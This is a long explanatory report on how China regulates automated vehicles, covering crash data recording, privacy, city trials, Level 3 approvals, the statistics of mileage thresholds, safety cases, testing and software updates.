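Local governments have their own requirements for vehicles in tests and trial services. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Xinjiang's rules, in force since 30 September 2026, require these vehicles to record data according to GB 44497-2024. A Guangzhou industry association has drafted a standard for separate monitoring devices in test vehicles, which would also collect crash data. In Shanghai, companies must suspend operation immediately and report to the authorities after certain serious crashes.

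In August 2026, four national agencies also began a year-long campaign on vehicle quality. Among other things, they are checking whether companies keep complete logs for investigations.

### The national platform

A planned mandatory standard, project 20265058-Q-339, would go further by covering the exchange of safety data between vehicles, company platforms and a national supervision platform, including how companies register and report safety events. It would apply to Level 2 driver assistance as well as automated driving. The standard has no legal force yet. The authorities assigned the project on 30 September 2026 and gave the drafters 18 months, so they should finish around March 2028 if they keep to the schedule.

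The September 2025 draft of the Level 2 safety standard also required a data recorder, according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet. Far more people use Level 2 than Level 3, so Level 2 cars may have a lot of data to report.

A national platform could reveal patterns that no single investigation would. Suppose cars from one manufacturer hit stationary maintenance lorries in three provinces. Each local police force would know about only one crash, but the national regulator could compare all three and check whether the software has a defect. If the platform also receives reports of near misses, the regulator might find the defect before anyone dies. How well this works will depend on which events companies must report and how quickly. The drafters have not yet publicly settled these rules.

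Article 100 of the draft traffic law would require companies to share data with regulators, according to the unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*.

### Privacy and data exports

These records can be sensitive because they contain the car's location, the driver's behaviour and pictures of people in the street who never agreed to be recorded. The recorder's drafters noted in 2020 that location and outside video needed further study for legal compliance, and in 2021 they discussed a unified permission system for reading the data. But the security clause in the 2022 draft covered only tampering, and the extraction clauses covered how to read the data but not who may read it. A standard port with a public manual helps honest investigators, but it could also help a thief or a jealous spouse unless another safeguard stops them.

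Other rules on vehicle data cover part of this gap. A recommended standard, GB/T 44464-2024, sets requirements for protecting personal information and "key data", according to SESEC's *China Releases General Requirements for Vehicle Data*. MIIT plans to replace it with a mandatory standard, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2028. The draft is open for comment until 19 December 2026. It has annexes on necessary personal information, how to identify "important data", and when companies may process data without a person's consent.

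These rules mainly protect people against companies and thieves. They do less to limit the state, which would routinely receive data through the national platform. A recorder that keeps 20 seconds around a crash reveals little about its owner's life, but a platform that collected every car's location all day would be a powerful surveillance tool. The planned standard concerns safety events, so its effect on privacy depends heavily on how broadly the final text defines those events.

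Chinese law also requires a government security assessment before a company sends important data abroad. Whether a crash record counts as important data will depend on what it contains. Video of a military base, for example, is more sensitive than video of an ordinary motorway. A German carmaker may therefore need engineers in China to investigate a crash there, even if the specialists who built the system work in Germany. For imported cars, Article 100 of the draft traffic law would require an entrusted company in China to take on data duties.

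The two mandatory standards on location data, due to take effect in October 2027, will add more rules. They are meant largely to protect national security, because a fleet of cars with cameras and precise positioning can map a country in great detail.

### What the public can find out

None of these rules gives the public access to crash data. The police, courts and regulators can obtain data for their own work, but a researcher who wants to compare the crash rates of two robotaxi companies has no national database. In the United States, the federal regulator publishes crash reports that companies must file.

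The public may not hear of some crashes. Sidley mentions an allegation that Chinese authorities censored reports of deadly crashes involving automated vehicles, but gives no details of any case and adds that some high-profile crashes still attracted wide attention. The allegation is weak evidence that censorship happened and doesn't show how common it might be, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out without public data.

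The lack of data also makes it hard to check whether the government is meeting its goals. In its industry plan for 2026 to 2030, it aims to make vehicles with an ADS substantially safer than human drivers. To test that, researchers would need the number of crashes, their severity and the distance driven under similar conditions. Regulators may soon have much of this information, but MIIT both supervises the industry and promotes it, so outside checks would be especially useful.

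Privacy and national security are good reasons to keep raw video and exact locations confidential. But they don't justify withholding aggregate figures, such as each company's crashes per million kilometres, because these would not reveal a passenger's route or the layout of a military base.

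## How did China move from local trials to national approval?

Companies had been testing automated vehicles on public roads in Chinese cities for more than eight years when the national government issued its mandatory safety standard in July 2026. The industry ministry, MIIT, had approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, each for a few roads in one city. This sequence fits the common account that cities tried out rules and the national government adopted what worked, but there is much less evidence that the results of the trials shaped the national rules.

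### City testing rules

In 2017, Beijing issued China's first rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads, according to Yu, Zhu and Zheng's law review article *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*. The city opened its first test route in January 2018, and Baidu received the first permits.

Under Beijing's trial testing rules, the city's transport commission, traffic police and industry bureau formed a joint working group to decide on applications. A committee of experts in fields from computing to law assessed each application, and an outside body supervised the tests day to day. Shanghai and Chongqing have similar joint groups today.

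In 2021, MIIT and other ministries issued national rules for road testing and demonstrations. Cities and provinces write their own detailed rules within this framework. For example, Chongqing's rules on motorway testing, issued in May 2026, cite the 2021 rules as part of their basis.

Yu and colleagues argue that it made sense for local governments to go first. The technology was immature, there was little commercial experience to learn from, and a national law would have affected traffic, insurance, product quality and criminal law at once. A city can change its rules faster, and its mistakes do less harm. They cite the precedent of electric bicycles, which provinces such as Jiangsu and Zhejiang regulated through lists of permitted models, registration and bans on tampering before comprehensive national rules existed. Baidu and Huawei funded research behind the article, and both companies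 benefit from early local permission, so its case for local laws may be somewhat one-sided.

Shenzhen's local law, in force since 1 August 2022, covers market access, registration and liability as well as testing. The city also has its own catalogue of approved automated vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that, under registration measures in force since March 2026, a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle can qualify for use within Shenzhen if it is in either the city's catalogue or the national one.

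The Level 3 "licences" that carmakers were announcing by 2023 were only test permits. BYD said it had received China's first in July 2023, and BMW obtained one in Shanghai that December, according to the Shanghai government's *BYD obtains conditional testing license for L3 autonomous driving on high-speed roads* (2023). An official at BAIC BluePark, which makes Arcfox cars, told Wu that no Level 3 car could yet be mass-produced, sold and driven on public roads (*China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, 2025).

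### The national pilot

On 17 November 2023, MIIT, the police ministry (MPS), and the ministries of housing and transport launched a pilot to close this gap. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, explain that the government selects Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that are ready for mass production, and that MIIT must approve each vehicle before it can join the road pilot. The road pilot takes place in a limited area with a safety officer in the driver's seat.

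A carmaker must apply in a consortium with the organisation that will use the cars. That organisation has to meet requirements on monitoring the cars in real time, managing safety staff, protecting data and bearing liability for crashes. Regulators therefore deal with a few professional operators instead of thousands of private owners.

Cities moved quickly to take part. Chongqing issued its own pilot measures on 23 December 2023, five weeks after the national notice. In 2024 it opened ten stretches of city road, totalling 36.57 km, and seven of urban expressway, totalling 88.94 km.

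In June 2024 the ministries selected nine consortia. Their carmakers included BYD, Changan, GAC, Nio and SAIC, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials*. Another 18 months passed before MIIT approved a vehicle from any of them.

### The first two approvals

On 15 December 2025, MIIT approved one car from Changan and one from Arcfox. Monika (2025), in *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment*, lists the limits:

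| Car | Top speed in Level 3 mode | Where it may drive itself |
|---|---|---|
| Changan Deepal SL03 | 50 km/h | In a single lane in congested traffic, on roads in Chongqing including parts of the Inner Ring Expressway, the New Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue |
| Arcfox Alpha S | 80 km/h | In a single lane, on roads in Beijing including parts of the Jing-Tai Expressway, the Airport North Expressway and the Daxing Airport Expressway |

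Neither car may change lanes by itself in this mode. The makers may not sell the cars to consumers during the pilot, and the authorities supervise them in real time, according to *L3 Autonomous Driving Permits Get Green Light* (Lin, 2025).

The cars' software enforces the limits on where drivers can use Level 3 mode. *首批L3级车型获准入许可 自动驾驶向商业化应用迈出关键一步*, by Wang and Wang, describes a reporter's test ride in the Arcfox. An icon lights up on the dashboard only when the car is on a pilot road, and the driver can then switch on Level 3 mode. Changan told Wu that it would extend the permitted area through software updates as policy changes.

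Sun Hang, one of the drafters of the mandatory standard, told Tang and Zhou (2025) that MIIT had chosen typical, low-risk roads to start small. A traffic jam on an urban expressway has no oncoming traffic and usually no pedestrians, and a collision at 50 km/h is much less dangerous than one at 120 km/h. But success on such roads is little evidence of how a system would handle a busy junction.

The Arcfox fleet began regular driving in January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). On 22 October, MIIT official Guo Shougang said a second round of approval pilots was under way, TMTPost's *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行* (2026) reported. He named only the Changan and BAIC approvals, so apparently no other cars had been approved in the ten months since those two.

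A city can grant a permit to test Level 3 driving without national approval of the product, so news of further "L3 permits" can make progress look faster than it is. GAC's Hyptec brand, for instance, has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, well above the limit for either approved car.

### From supervised tests to paid driverless rides

Within a city, robotaxi companies begin with road testing, usually with a safety officer on board. They then move to demonstration, in which the vehicles carry passengers or goods on a trial basis. Companies may charge for rides only at a later stage. Removing the safety officer requires further steps.

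Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, has some of the most explicit thresholds. Its rules have been in force since 25 September 2026. A vehicle generally needs 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving on the proposed routes before its first demonstration, without disqualifying traffic violations or crashes for which it was responsible. To run a paid service with nobody in the driver's seat, the company needs:

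- at least 20 qualifying test plates, demonstration plates or vehicle registrations in China
- 200,000 km of road testing and 100,000 km of demonstration
- 10,000 passengers carried in demonstrations, if the service is for passengers.

Each vehicle must also have completed 240 hours or 1,000 km of demonstration.

Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, sets lower totals but requires more of the driving to be local. Before a company first tests with an empty driver's seat, it generally needs 15,000 km of road testing in Pingshan, which can be combined across up to five vehicles of the same configuration. The company then needs 8,000 km of driverless testing before it can begin a driverless demonstration.

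Shanghai's measures require any vehicle in paid commercial service to be in MIIT's national catalogue of approved products, and its operator must hold the usual transport permits. A vehicle without national approval therefore cannot enter commercial service in Shanghai, however far it has driven in tests.

| | Jiangmen | Pingshan | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 25 September 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
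| Main condition for paid driverless service | 200,000 km of testing and 100,000 km of demonstration by the company | Local testing, then driverless testing, then 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration by each vehicle | National product approval, registration and transport permits |
| Remote supervision | At least one safety officer for every three vehicles | A system for monitoring vehicles remotely and intervening or arranging human control | In tests and demonstrations, one officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with approval |

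Jiangmen also sets requirements for remote officers, including 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of operating test vehicles by remote control. These requirements are a useful addition because a ratio of one to three is of little use if the officers cannot do the job.

### What a mileage threshold can show

Robotaxis can reach these distances quickly. One that drives 300 km a day would cover 1,000 km in less than four days. Five would cover Pingshan's 15,000 km in ten days, and 20 would cover Jiangmen's combined 300,000 km in 50 days.

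The choice between 240 hours and 1,000 km is also odd. A vehicle that averages more than about 4 km/h, a walking pace, reaches 1,000 km first, so the 240-hour option hardly matters for a normal car. The same pair of numbers appears in the rules of Jiangmen, Pingshan, Jining and Yantai, so it probably comes from the 2021 national framework rather than each city's own trials.

Even the larger totals are weak evidence about serious crashes. Suppose that good human drivers cause one serious crash per million kilometres (a figure chosen only to make the sums easy). If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of driving a given distance without one is e^(−rate × distance):

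- An ADS as safe as these drivers has an 82 percent chance of completing 200,000 km without a serious crash.
- An ADS five times as dangerous still has a 37 percent chance.
- An ADS a hundred times as dangerous has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 km without one.

To be 95 percent confident that the ADS is at least as safe as the human drivers, the company would need to drive about 3 million km without a serious crash, which is 15 times Jiangmen's testing threshold.

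The kind of driving matters too, since a company could collect most of its distance on wide, quiet roads at night. If it updates its software partway through, some of the total comes from an older version. Shanghai partly addresses the software problem by requiring its joint working group to approve material changes before a company makes them.

A threshold can still filter out companies with almost no experience, and driving 1,000 km on a particular route should reveal a junction that the vehicle repeatedly gets wrong. But meeting the threshold can't show that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

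Some of the alternatives use more informative measures. Tianjin's draft safety assessment, open for comment until 8 October 2026, would also consider how often a human had to make a critical intervention, how much of the driving was automated, how much of the area the vehicles covered and how often they crashed. Just Auto's *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China* reports Changan's claim that it tested 185 categories of scenario, 49 percent more than the regulatory benchmark, and met a complex risk every 38.9 km on average. Describing tests by type of scenario is more useful than giving a total distance, but outsiders would also need the results.

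### From recommended to mandatory standard

While cities were running trials, national committees were writing standards. The recommended standard for ADS, GB/T 44721-2024, took effect on 29 September 2024. *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, by Zhang, Zhu and Xu, reports that MIIT proposed a mandatory standard in its work plan for 2025. China issued the mandatory standard 22 months after the recommended one took effect.

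The voluntary 2024 standard concentrates on how the system drives, responds to failures and communicates with its user. The mandatory standard also regulates the company, which must manage safety throughout the product's life and assemble a safety case. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that companies must carry out simulations, track tests and road trials before they deploy the technology.

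Three recommended standards set out the methods for these tests on tracks (published in 2022), on public roads (2024) and in simulation (January 2026). They will become more important once a mandatory standard relies on them. The drafters are already amending the road-testing standard and propose that the amendment take effect on the same day as the mandatory standard.

Zhang and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, expected national standards to adopt local pilot requirements on functional safety, user interaction and data recording. The clearest examples come from Shenzhen, which published local standards on data recorders, design operating conditions and motorway driving systems in 2023. National standards on data recorders and automated driving systems followed in 2024, and one on design operating conditions in 2025.

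However, a later standard did not necessarily copy an earlier one. The national committee had already published its draft on data recorders in 2022, so Shenzhen may have borrowed from that draft. Other requirements in the mandatory standard follow foreign examples. MIIT says the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN's new global regulation on ADS.

### A test of traffic rules

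Article 96 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would add another condition to national approval. To be approved for production or import, an automated vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. A qualified testing institution would carry out the test.

Safe driving and lawful driving overlap but are not the same. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks the law but may endanger nobody. If a broken-down van blocks the only lane, the safest way past may be to cross a solid line. The test will have to allow for such cases, or it will favour cars that stop behind the van.

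The MPS, China's police ministry, is organising the drafting of a mandatory standard that sets out the content and methods of the test. Public consultation on the draft began on 3 September 2026. The standard has an 18-month schedule from January 2026 and would take effect 12 months after publication. If drafting takes the full 18 months, the test will start in mid-2028, a year after GB 44721-2026 takes effect. MIIT would still decide whether to approve a vehicle, but it would have to take account of a test that the MPS had largely designed.

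Article 96 would also change where automated vehicles can drive themselves. At present, the two approved cars may use Level 3 mode only on roads chosen by the authorities. Under the draft, the owner of a registered vehicle could use its ADS anywhere within its design operating conditions, and the manufacturer would have to prevent its activation outside them. If those conditions were motorways in clear weather below 80 km/h, for example, the car could drive itself on motorways in other provinces as well as in its pilot city.

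### Did the trials change the rules?

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described a decades-old pattern in which the central government sets goals, local governments try out ways to meet them, and the centre decides which to extend nationwide. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes a similar transition from local experiments to national standards in automated driving.

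The government intends to learn in this way. Yu and colleagues note that its transport plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged local laws as a way to gain experience for national ones. Some people can also carry lessons from one to the other. Sun Hang, for example, explained the 2025 approvals to the press and helped draft the mandatory standard. The drafters also tested a data recorder on a Changan car, which is direct evidence of a trial informing a standard, although this was a technical test and not a trial of a city's rules.

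Cities also revise their rules often. Changsha is on its fifth version, and Jiangmen replaced its 2025 rules the following year. A city may revise its rules because it is learning, but it may also be trying to attract companies or keep up with its neighbours.

The timing of the mandatory standard fits poorly with the idea that regulators learned by experiment. MIIT proposed the standard in 2025, before it had approved any Level 3 cars. The Arcfox fleet started regular driving in January 2026, and MIIT published the first full draft in February. Results from the national pilot can therefore have had little effect on that draft, though they may have influenced later changes. MIIT could have learned more from the assessments that led to the approvals, which began earlier, particularly about how to judge a manufacturer's evidence. Earlier city tests could also have helped, but Yu and colleagues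 say that the trials had produced little commercial data and few disputes over crashes for lawmakers to study.

The origins of the vehicle standard affect what we can learn from it about frontier AI. If city trials supplied most of its content, regulators would find it hard to write a similar standard for AI models without comparable trials. A lack of trials would be less of an obstacle if the content came mainly from expert committees, manufacturers and foreign rules.

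Even a well-run trial can mislead if it takes place somewhere unusual. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied Chinese policy experiments since 1980 in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). They found that more than 80 percent were run in localities that were better off than average, and that local politicians put in extra resources to make the experiments succeed. The central government did not fully account for either factor when it drew its conclusions.

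The Level 3 pilot has similar features. Beijing and Chongqing are large cities with their own automotive industries, and each approved car is running in its maker's home city. A local government that hopes a carmaker will bring jobs and prestige has a reason to give that company's trial good roads, plenty of staff and close attention. A poorer city may not be able to provide the same support when the cars arrive.

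The rivalry between cities was visible within days of the approvals. Chongqing issued a Level 3 licence plate to Changan on 20 December 2025, which Peng reported as China's first in *China grants first L3 autonomous driving approval for passenger vehicles*. Three days later Beijing issued plates to three Arcfox cars, which the Beijing government also called a national first in *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). Yu and colleagues regard regulatory competition as an advantage because it pushes cities to accommodate new technology. But it can also push a city to relax a rule because a neighbour has, without evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

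Local rules also differ in ways that are hard to explain as experiments. Pingshan's rules for small driverless vehicles cover street-cleaning robots, but those of Longgang, another Shenzhen district, exclude them. In Jiaxing, the police pursue the vehicle's owner or manager for a traffic violation that the ADS caused, whereas the draft national law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible. Companies have to repeat paperwork because of such differences. *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026) reports that Sun Yin, the chairman of a Shanghai development group, called for one-stop approvals so that companies would not have to "jump through multiple hoops". Some places do accept results from elsewhere. Yantai, for instance, halves its testing threshold for low-speed vehicles that another city has authorised for commercial demonstrations.

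Differences between cities' rules could be useful if someone measured their effects. Shanghai starts with one remote officer per vehicle, while Jiangmen allows one for every three from the outset. No public figures show how often vehicles in either city need help, how long they wait for it or how often they crash. If both cities published these figures, regulators elsewhere could adjust for differences in traffic and technology and estimate whether the extra staff make the service safer.

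## What must a manufacturer prove about safety?

From 1 July 2027, a company that wants to sell a new Level 3 or Level 4 model in China will have to pass three inspections under GB 44721-2026. Inspectors will examine how the company manages safety, read its written case that this particular system is safe, and test the vehicle.

| Inspection | What the inspectors examine |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | The company's processes for finding and reducing risks, from design until after sale |
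| Safety case | The claims, arguments and evidence for one ADS |
| Confirmation tests | The ADS itself, on a track, on public roads and in simulation |

MIIT's announcement assigns the confirmation tests to third-party testing organisations but does not specify who will carry out the other two inspections. Xiao and Ge report that carmakers must submit their safety documents to regulators before launching a model, and that regulators can review the management system periodically. MIIT makes the final decision because it will enforce the standard through type approval, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

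### The safety management system

Suppose a test driver reports that a car braked late for a cyclist. In a well-run company, someone logs the report, an engineer works out how serious it is, and a manager has the authority to delay the release until the fault is fixed. A safety management system is the set of processes that makes this happen every time, even if the test driver doesn't follow up.

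The standard divides the system into safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. Gu Gongyao, a vice-president of the driving-software company Momenta, told Yicai that it also covers managing design, production and safety after deployment. Momenta took part in discussions of the standard.

The system must also cover suppliers. Many carmakers buy their driving software from companies like Momenta, and a carmaker that doesn't understand the software can hardly manage its risks. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, expects the standard to put more pressure on smaller carmakers that rely on purchased systems.

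The guide to the 2023 national pilot gives an idea of what inspectors may look for. It required a carmaker to have a dedicated organisation for designing these vehicles, with full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Another team had to deal with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

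Inspecting the company makes sense because the product will change after approval, and inspectors cannot repeat every test for each change. But a company can write excellent procedures and ignore them when a launch is late, so the periodic reviews may matter more than the first inspection.

### The safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and some AI developers now write them for their models.

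The rules for the safety case are in the longest annex of the standard, which takes up 17 pages. Under the February draft, the manufacturer had to provide:

- a description of what the ADS does, including the conditions for switching it on and off
- the main hardware and software components, and how the ADS connects to the rest of the vehicle
- the risks that the company has identified, and how it has reduced, mitigated or accepted each one
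- a summary of its hazard analysis
- the criteria and targets for its tests.

In a safety case, the company must state which risks remain and justify accepting them. It does not have to show that it has eliminated every risk.

The draft annex also sorted hazardous scenarios by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, according to Sidley. This scale, common in the car industry, runs from A to D. A rating depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. A loss of braking at motorway speed is rated D, which requires the most rigorous engineering.

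*从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* (刘, 2026) reports that the June draft required companies to set all this out as claims, arguments and evidence. The number of kilometres driven or cities covered is no longer enough by itself. Companies have to explain under what conditions the system achieves its performance, how they verified this, and how they control the risk when something fails.

### A safety case for one hazard

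The following extract from a safety case, including its figures, is invented. The hazard is that a robotaxi hits a pedestrian at night.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets at up to 50 km/h, the robotaxi does not hit an adult who walks into its path at night, as long as the person is visible from at least 25 metres away. |
| Argument | The car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h: 7 metres during a half-second delay and 16 metres of braking at 6 m/s². Its laser sensor works in the dark and detects a person in dark clothes at 60 metres. If that sensor fails, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver using its cameras. |
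| Evidence | 300 track runs with a dummy in dark clothes, all without contact; 100,000 simulated crossings with different clothing, walking speeds and weather; a comparison of the simulation with the track runs; records of every late detection during night driving on public roads. |
| Remaining risk | If someone steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car would hit them at about 45 km/h. The company therefore limits the car to 30 km/h beside parked vans, and from that speed it can stop in just under 10 metres. It accepts the risk that someone steps out even closer. |

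MIIT says inspectors will check whether the safety case is complete and robust. To test completeness, an inspector might ask about a child, a wheelchair user or a drunk man lying in the road, since the claim covers only walking adults. To test robustness, she might ask what happens when the laser sensor is dirty but has not failed. The car might then detect people at 20 metres instead of 60 without starting a minimal risk maneuver, and the argument would no longer hold.

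She should also be wary of the 300 successful track runs. A system that hits the dummy once in a hundred runs on average still has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without hitting it.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the company writes them about its own product and has a strong incentive to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Whether China's safety cases turn out better will depend on how hard inspectors look for flaws in them.

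### The confirmation tests

The third-party tests check whether the ADS does what the manufacturer has described. They follow the three recommended standards for track, road and simulation testing, and each method makes up for a weakness in the others. On a track, testers can repeatedly move a dummy into the car's path without hurting anyone, but they test only the situations they thought of. Public roads expose the car to situations nobody planned, but few of them are dangerous. Simulation can produce thousands of variations on a dangerous crossing, but its results are misleading if the simulated sensors perform better than the real ones.

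The June draft therefore required companies to verify that their simulation tools agreed with tests of real vehicles. The manufacturer also has to run its own simulation, track and road tests during development, before the third party gets involved. (A summary by the state broadcaster's finance channel, CCTV Finance, calls simulation optional, but MIIT's announcement lists it among the manufacturer's duties.)

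MIIT says the standard has uniform test scenarios suited to Chinese roads. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, gave Xinhua the example of electric bicycles. They are very common in Chinese cities, and an ADS trained mostly on cars and pedestrians may predict their movements badly.

The standard doesn't prescribe the equipment a car must have, so a car that relies on cameras alone can pass if it performs well enough. In June 2026 a rumour spread online that the standard would force Level 4 cars to carry lidar, the laser sensor in the example above. Ian reports in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* that Yu Tao, a vice-president of the carmaker XPeng, publicly denied the rumour.

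### As safe as a competent and attentive driver

The standard requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and not to pose unreasonable risks to its users or anyone else on the road. This wording is close to the "competent and careful human driver" in the UN's global regulation, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

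This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that such drivers cover 5 percent of the total distance driven but cause 40 percent of fatal crashes (invented figures). Everyone else then causes 60 percent of fatal crashes over 95 percent of the distance, so their fatal crash rate is about 63 percent of the average. An ADS that only matched the national average would fall well short of the benchmark.

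Crash statistics do not record who was competent and attentive, so another approach is to define a model driver and compare the ADS with it in particular situations. Suppose the model driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, this driver needs about 28 metres to stop:

- If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so an ADS that hits the pedestrian fails.
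- If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the model driver hits them at about 22 km/h, so the ADS must do no worse than that.

A laboratory can test this, but the result depends heavily on the choice of driver model. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the model driver needs nearly 35 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian in both cases, so an ADS could do the same and still match the benchmark. A company could instead measure how alert, experienced drivers react in a simulator, though people who know they are in an experiment are probably more attentive than usual.

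It is also unclear whether the ADS must match the human driver in every situation or only overall. An ADS never gets tired and may react faster than any human, but it may fail to understand a police officer waving it through a red light. If it prevents ten deaths that a good driver would have caused, and causes one that a good driver would easily have avoided, it is safer by the overall count. The family of the person who died may disagree, and so may an official deciding whether the ADS poses an "unreasonable risk".

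### Why mileage alone can't prove it

The most direct evidence of safety would be a fleet's record of driving a very long way without killing anyone. Such evidence is hard to gather because fatal crashes are rare.

Take a target of at most one fatal crash per 100 million km. The formula used for the local mileage thresholds, e^(−rate × distance), again gives the chance of driving a distance without such a crash. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the target, the company has to drive far enough that an ADS exactly at the target would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

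- e^(−rate × distance) = 0.05
- rate × distance = ln 20, or about 3
- distance = 3 × 100 million km = 300 million km.

The Arcfox fleet in Beijing would have to drive about 2,000 times as far as it had by October 2026. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 km a day, would take almost three years to cover that distance.

That assumes no fatal crashes. If one occurs, the distance needed rises to about 474 million km. Even an ADS twice as safe as the target has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million km without a fatal crash.

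Software updates are an even bigger problem here than for the local thresholds, because the company will have replaced the software many times in three years and someone would have to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. There is also an ethical problem, because driving 300 million km to find out whether the system kills people means testing it on public roads.

Less serious events are more common, so manufacturers can estimate their rate sooner. But a low rate of minor collisions does not guarantee a low rate of deaths. An ADS could handle low-speed traffic very well and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry blocking a motorway.

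The authorities therefore have to rely mostly on the argument and the tests before sale, but they can use the growing mileage after sale to check whether the argument was right.

### Software updates

The inspectors approve a system that will soon change. The company collects data from its cars, trains a new version of the software and sends it to the whole fleet, perhaps every few weeks. The ADS in a customer's car generally does not learn by itself between updates.

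GB 44496-2024, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates vehicle software updates. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that it requires manufacturers to have a management system for these updates and sets technical requirements and tests for the vehicle, including for over-the-air updates.

Whether the company also needs permission depends on MIIT's approval rules. The ministry's 2021 opinions on the approval of connected vehicles distinguish between updates according to what they change:

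| Update | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Any update over the air, such as a new map display | File it with MIIT beforehand |
| One that changes technical parameters for safety, energy saving, the environment or theft prevention | Report the change to MIIT in advance |
| One that adds or updates an automated driving function | Obtain approval first |

GB 44721-2026 will affect these decisions because it sets criteria for when two vehicles count as the same type. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists these criteria among the changes from the 2024 standard. In the June draft, they included the ADS software, the sensing system, the driving functions, the design operating conditions and the minimal risk maneuver. An update that extends a motorway system to city streets would therefore probably count as a new type and need a new approval.

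Retrained neural networks are the difficult case. Suppose the robotaxi in the safety case above keeps braking for plastic bags. The company retrains its network and the problem disappears, but the new version also detects people in dark coats half a second later. At 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres in that half second, so it now needs 30 metres to stop instead of 23, and the original claim is false. The company did not intend to change how the car detects pedestrians, and a reviewer who looked only at the stated purpose of the update would miss the change.

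The company should therefore repeat the pedestrian tests after each retraining, even if the update doesn't involve pedestrians. Simulation makes this affordable. But if every update had to wait six months for approval, the cars would drive for those six months with faults the company already knew how to fix. A sensible rule would let a company release small updates quickly if they passed a fixed set of old tests, and require full approval only for new capabilities.

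In October 2026, MIIT and three other agencies published a draft notice on testing innovative vehicle designs. The draft covers the validation of software functions. Comments closed on 10 November, and the draft does not yet have legal force. GB/T 48140-2026, a recommended standard on managing quality and defects in automotive software, took effect on 1 December.

### How much should the approvers decide?

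Two competent inspectors could read the pedestrian safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable". Sidley contrasts this with American federal vehicle standards, which by law must be objective and specific, so two laboratories should get the same result.

An official could use this discretion to approve a weak safety case from a major local employer, or to keep asking a foreign competitor for more evidence. Outsiders would struggle to notice either, because safety cases contain trade secrets and are unlikely to become public.

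The concern is greatest at Level 4, where the draft was least specific and approvers will have to rely most on their own judgement.

The usual objection to fixed tests is that no list of them can cover open-ended driving. If eight things can vary in a pedestrian crossing, such as the car's speed, the light, the rain and the person's clothing, and each has ten possible values, there are 100 million combinations with just one pedestrian. A company that knows the tests in advance can also tune its system to pass them.

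The countries negotiating the UN rules reached a similar view. Japan's representative said the UN drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The requirements for the safety case and its supporting tests apply to both levels, so the limited rules for Level 4 are also less alarming than they look.

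This reply is right that fixed tests are not enough, but that is no reason to have few of them. A robotaxi that cannot stop for a dummy at 30 km/h in daylight should fail, however good its safety case is. The standard's uniform test scenarios can set minimum requirements like this one, and MIIT could add numerical criteria for particular kinds of Level 4 vehicle, such as robotaxis or delivery vans, as it learns more about them.

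The ministry could also narrow its discretion by publishing how it interprets vague terms. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a non-binding guide that UN negotiators have prepared to help manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the UN rules in the same way. MIIT has promised to explain GB 44721-2026 to the industry before the standard takes effect. Worked examples of safety cases that passed and failed, with trade secrets removed, would help companies more than another definition of "reasonable".

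## What happens after a crash or a failure?

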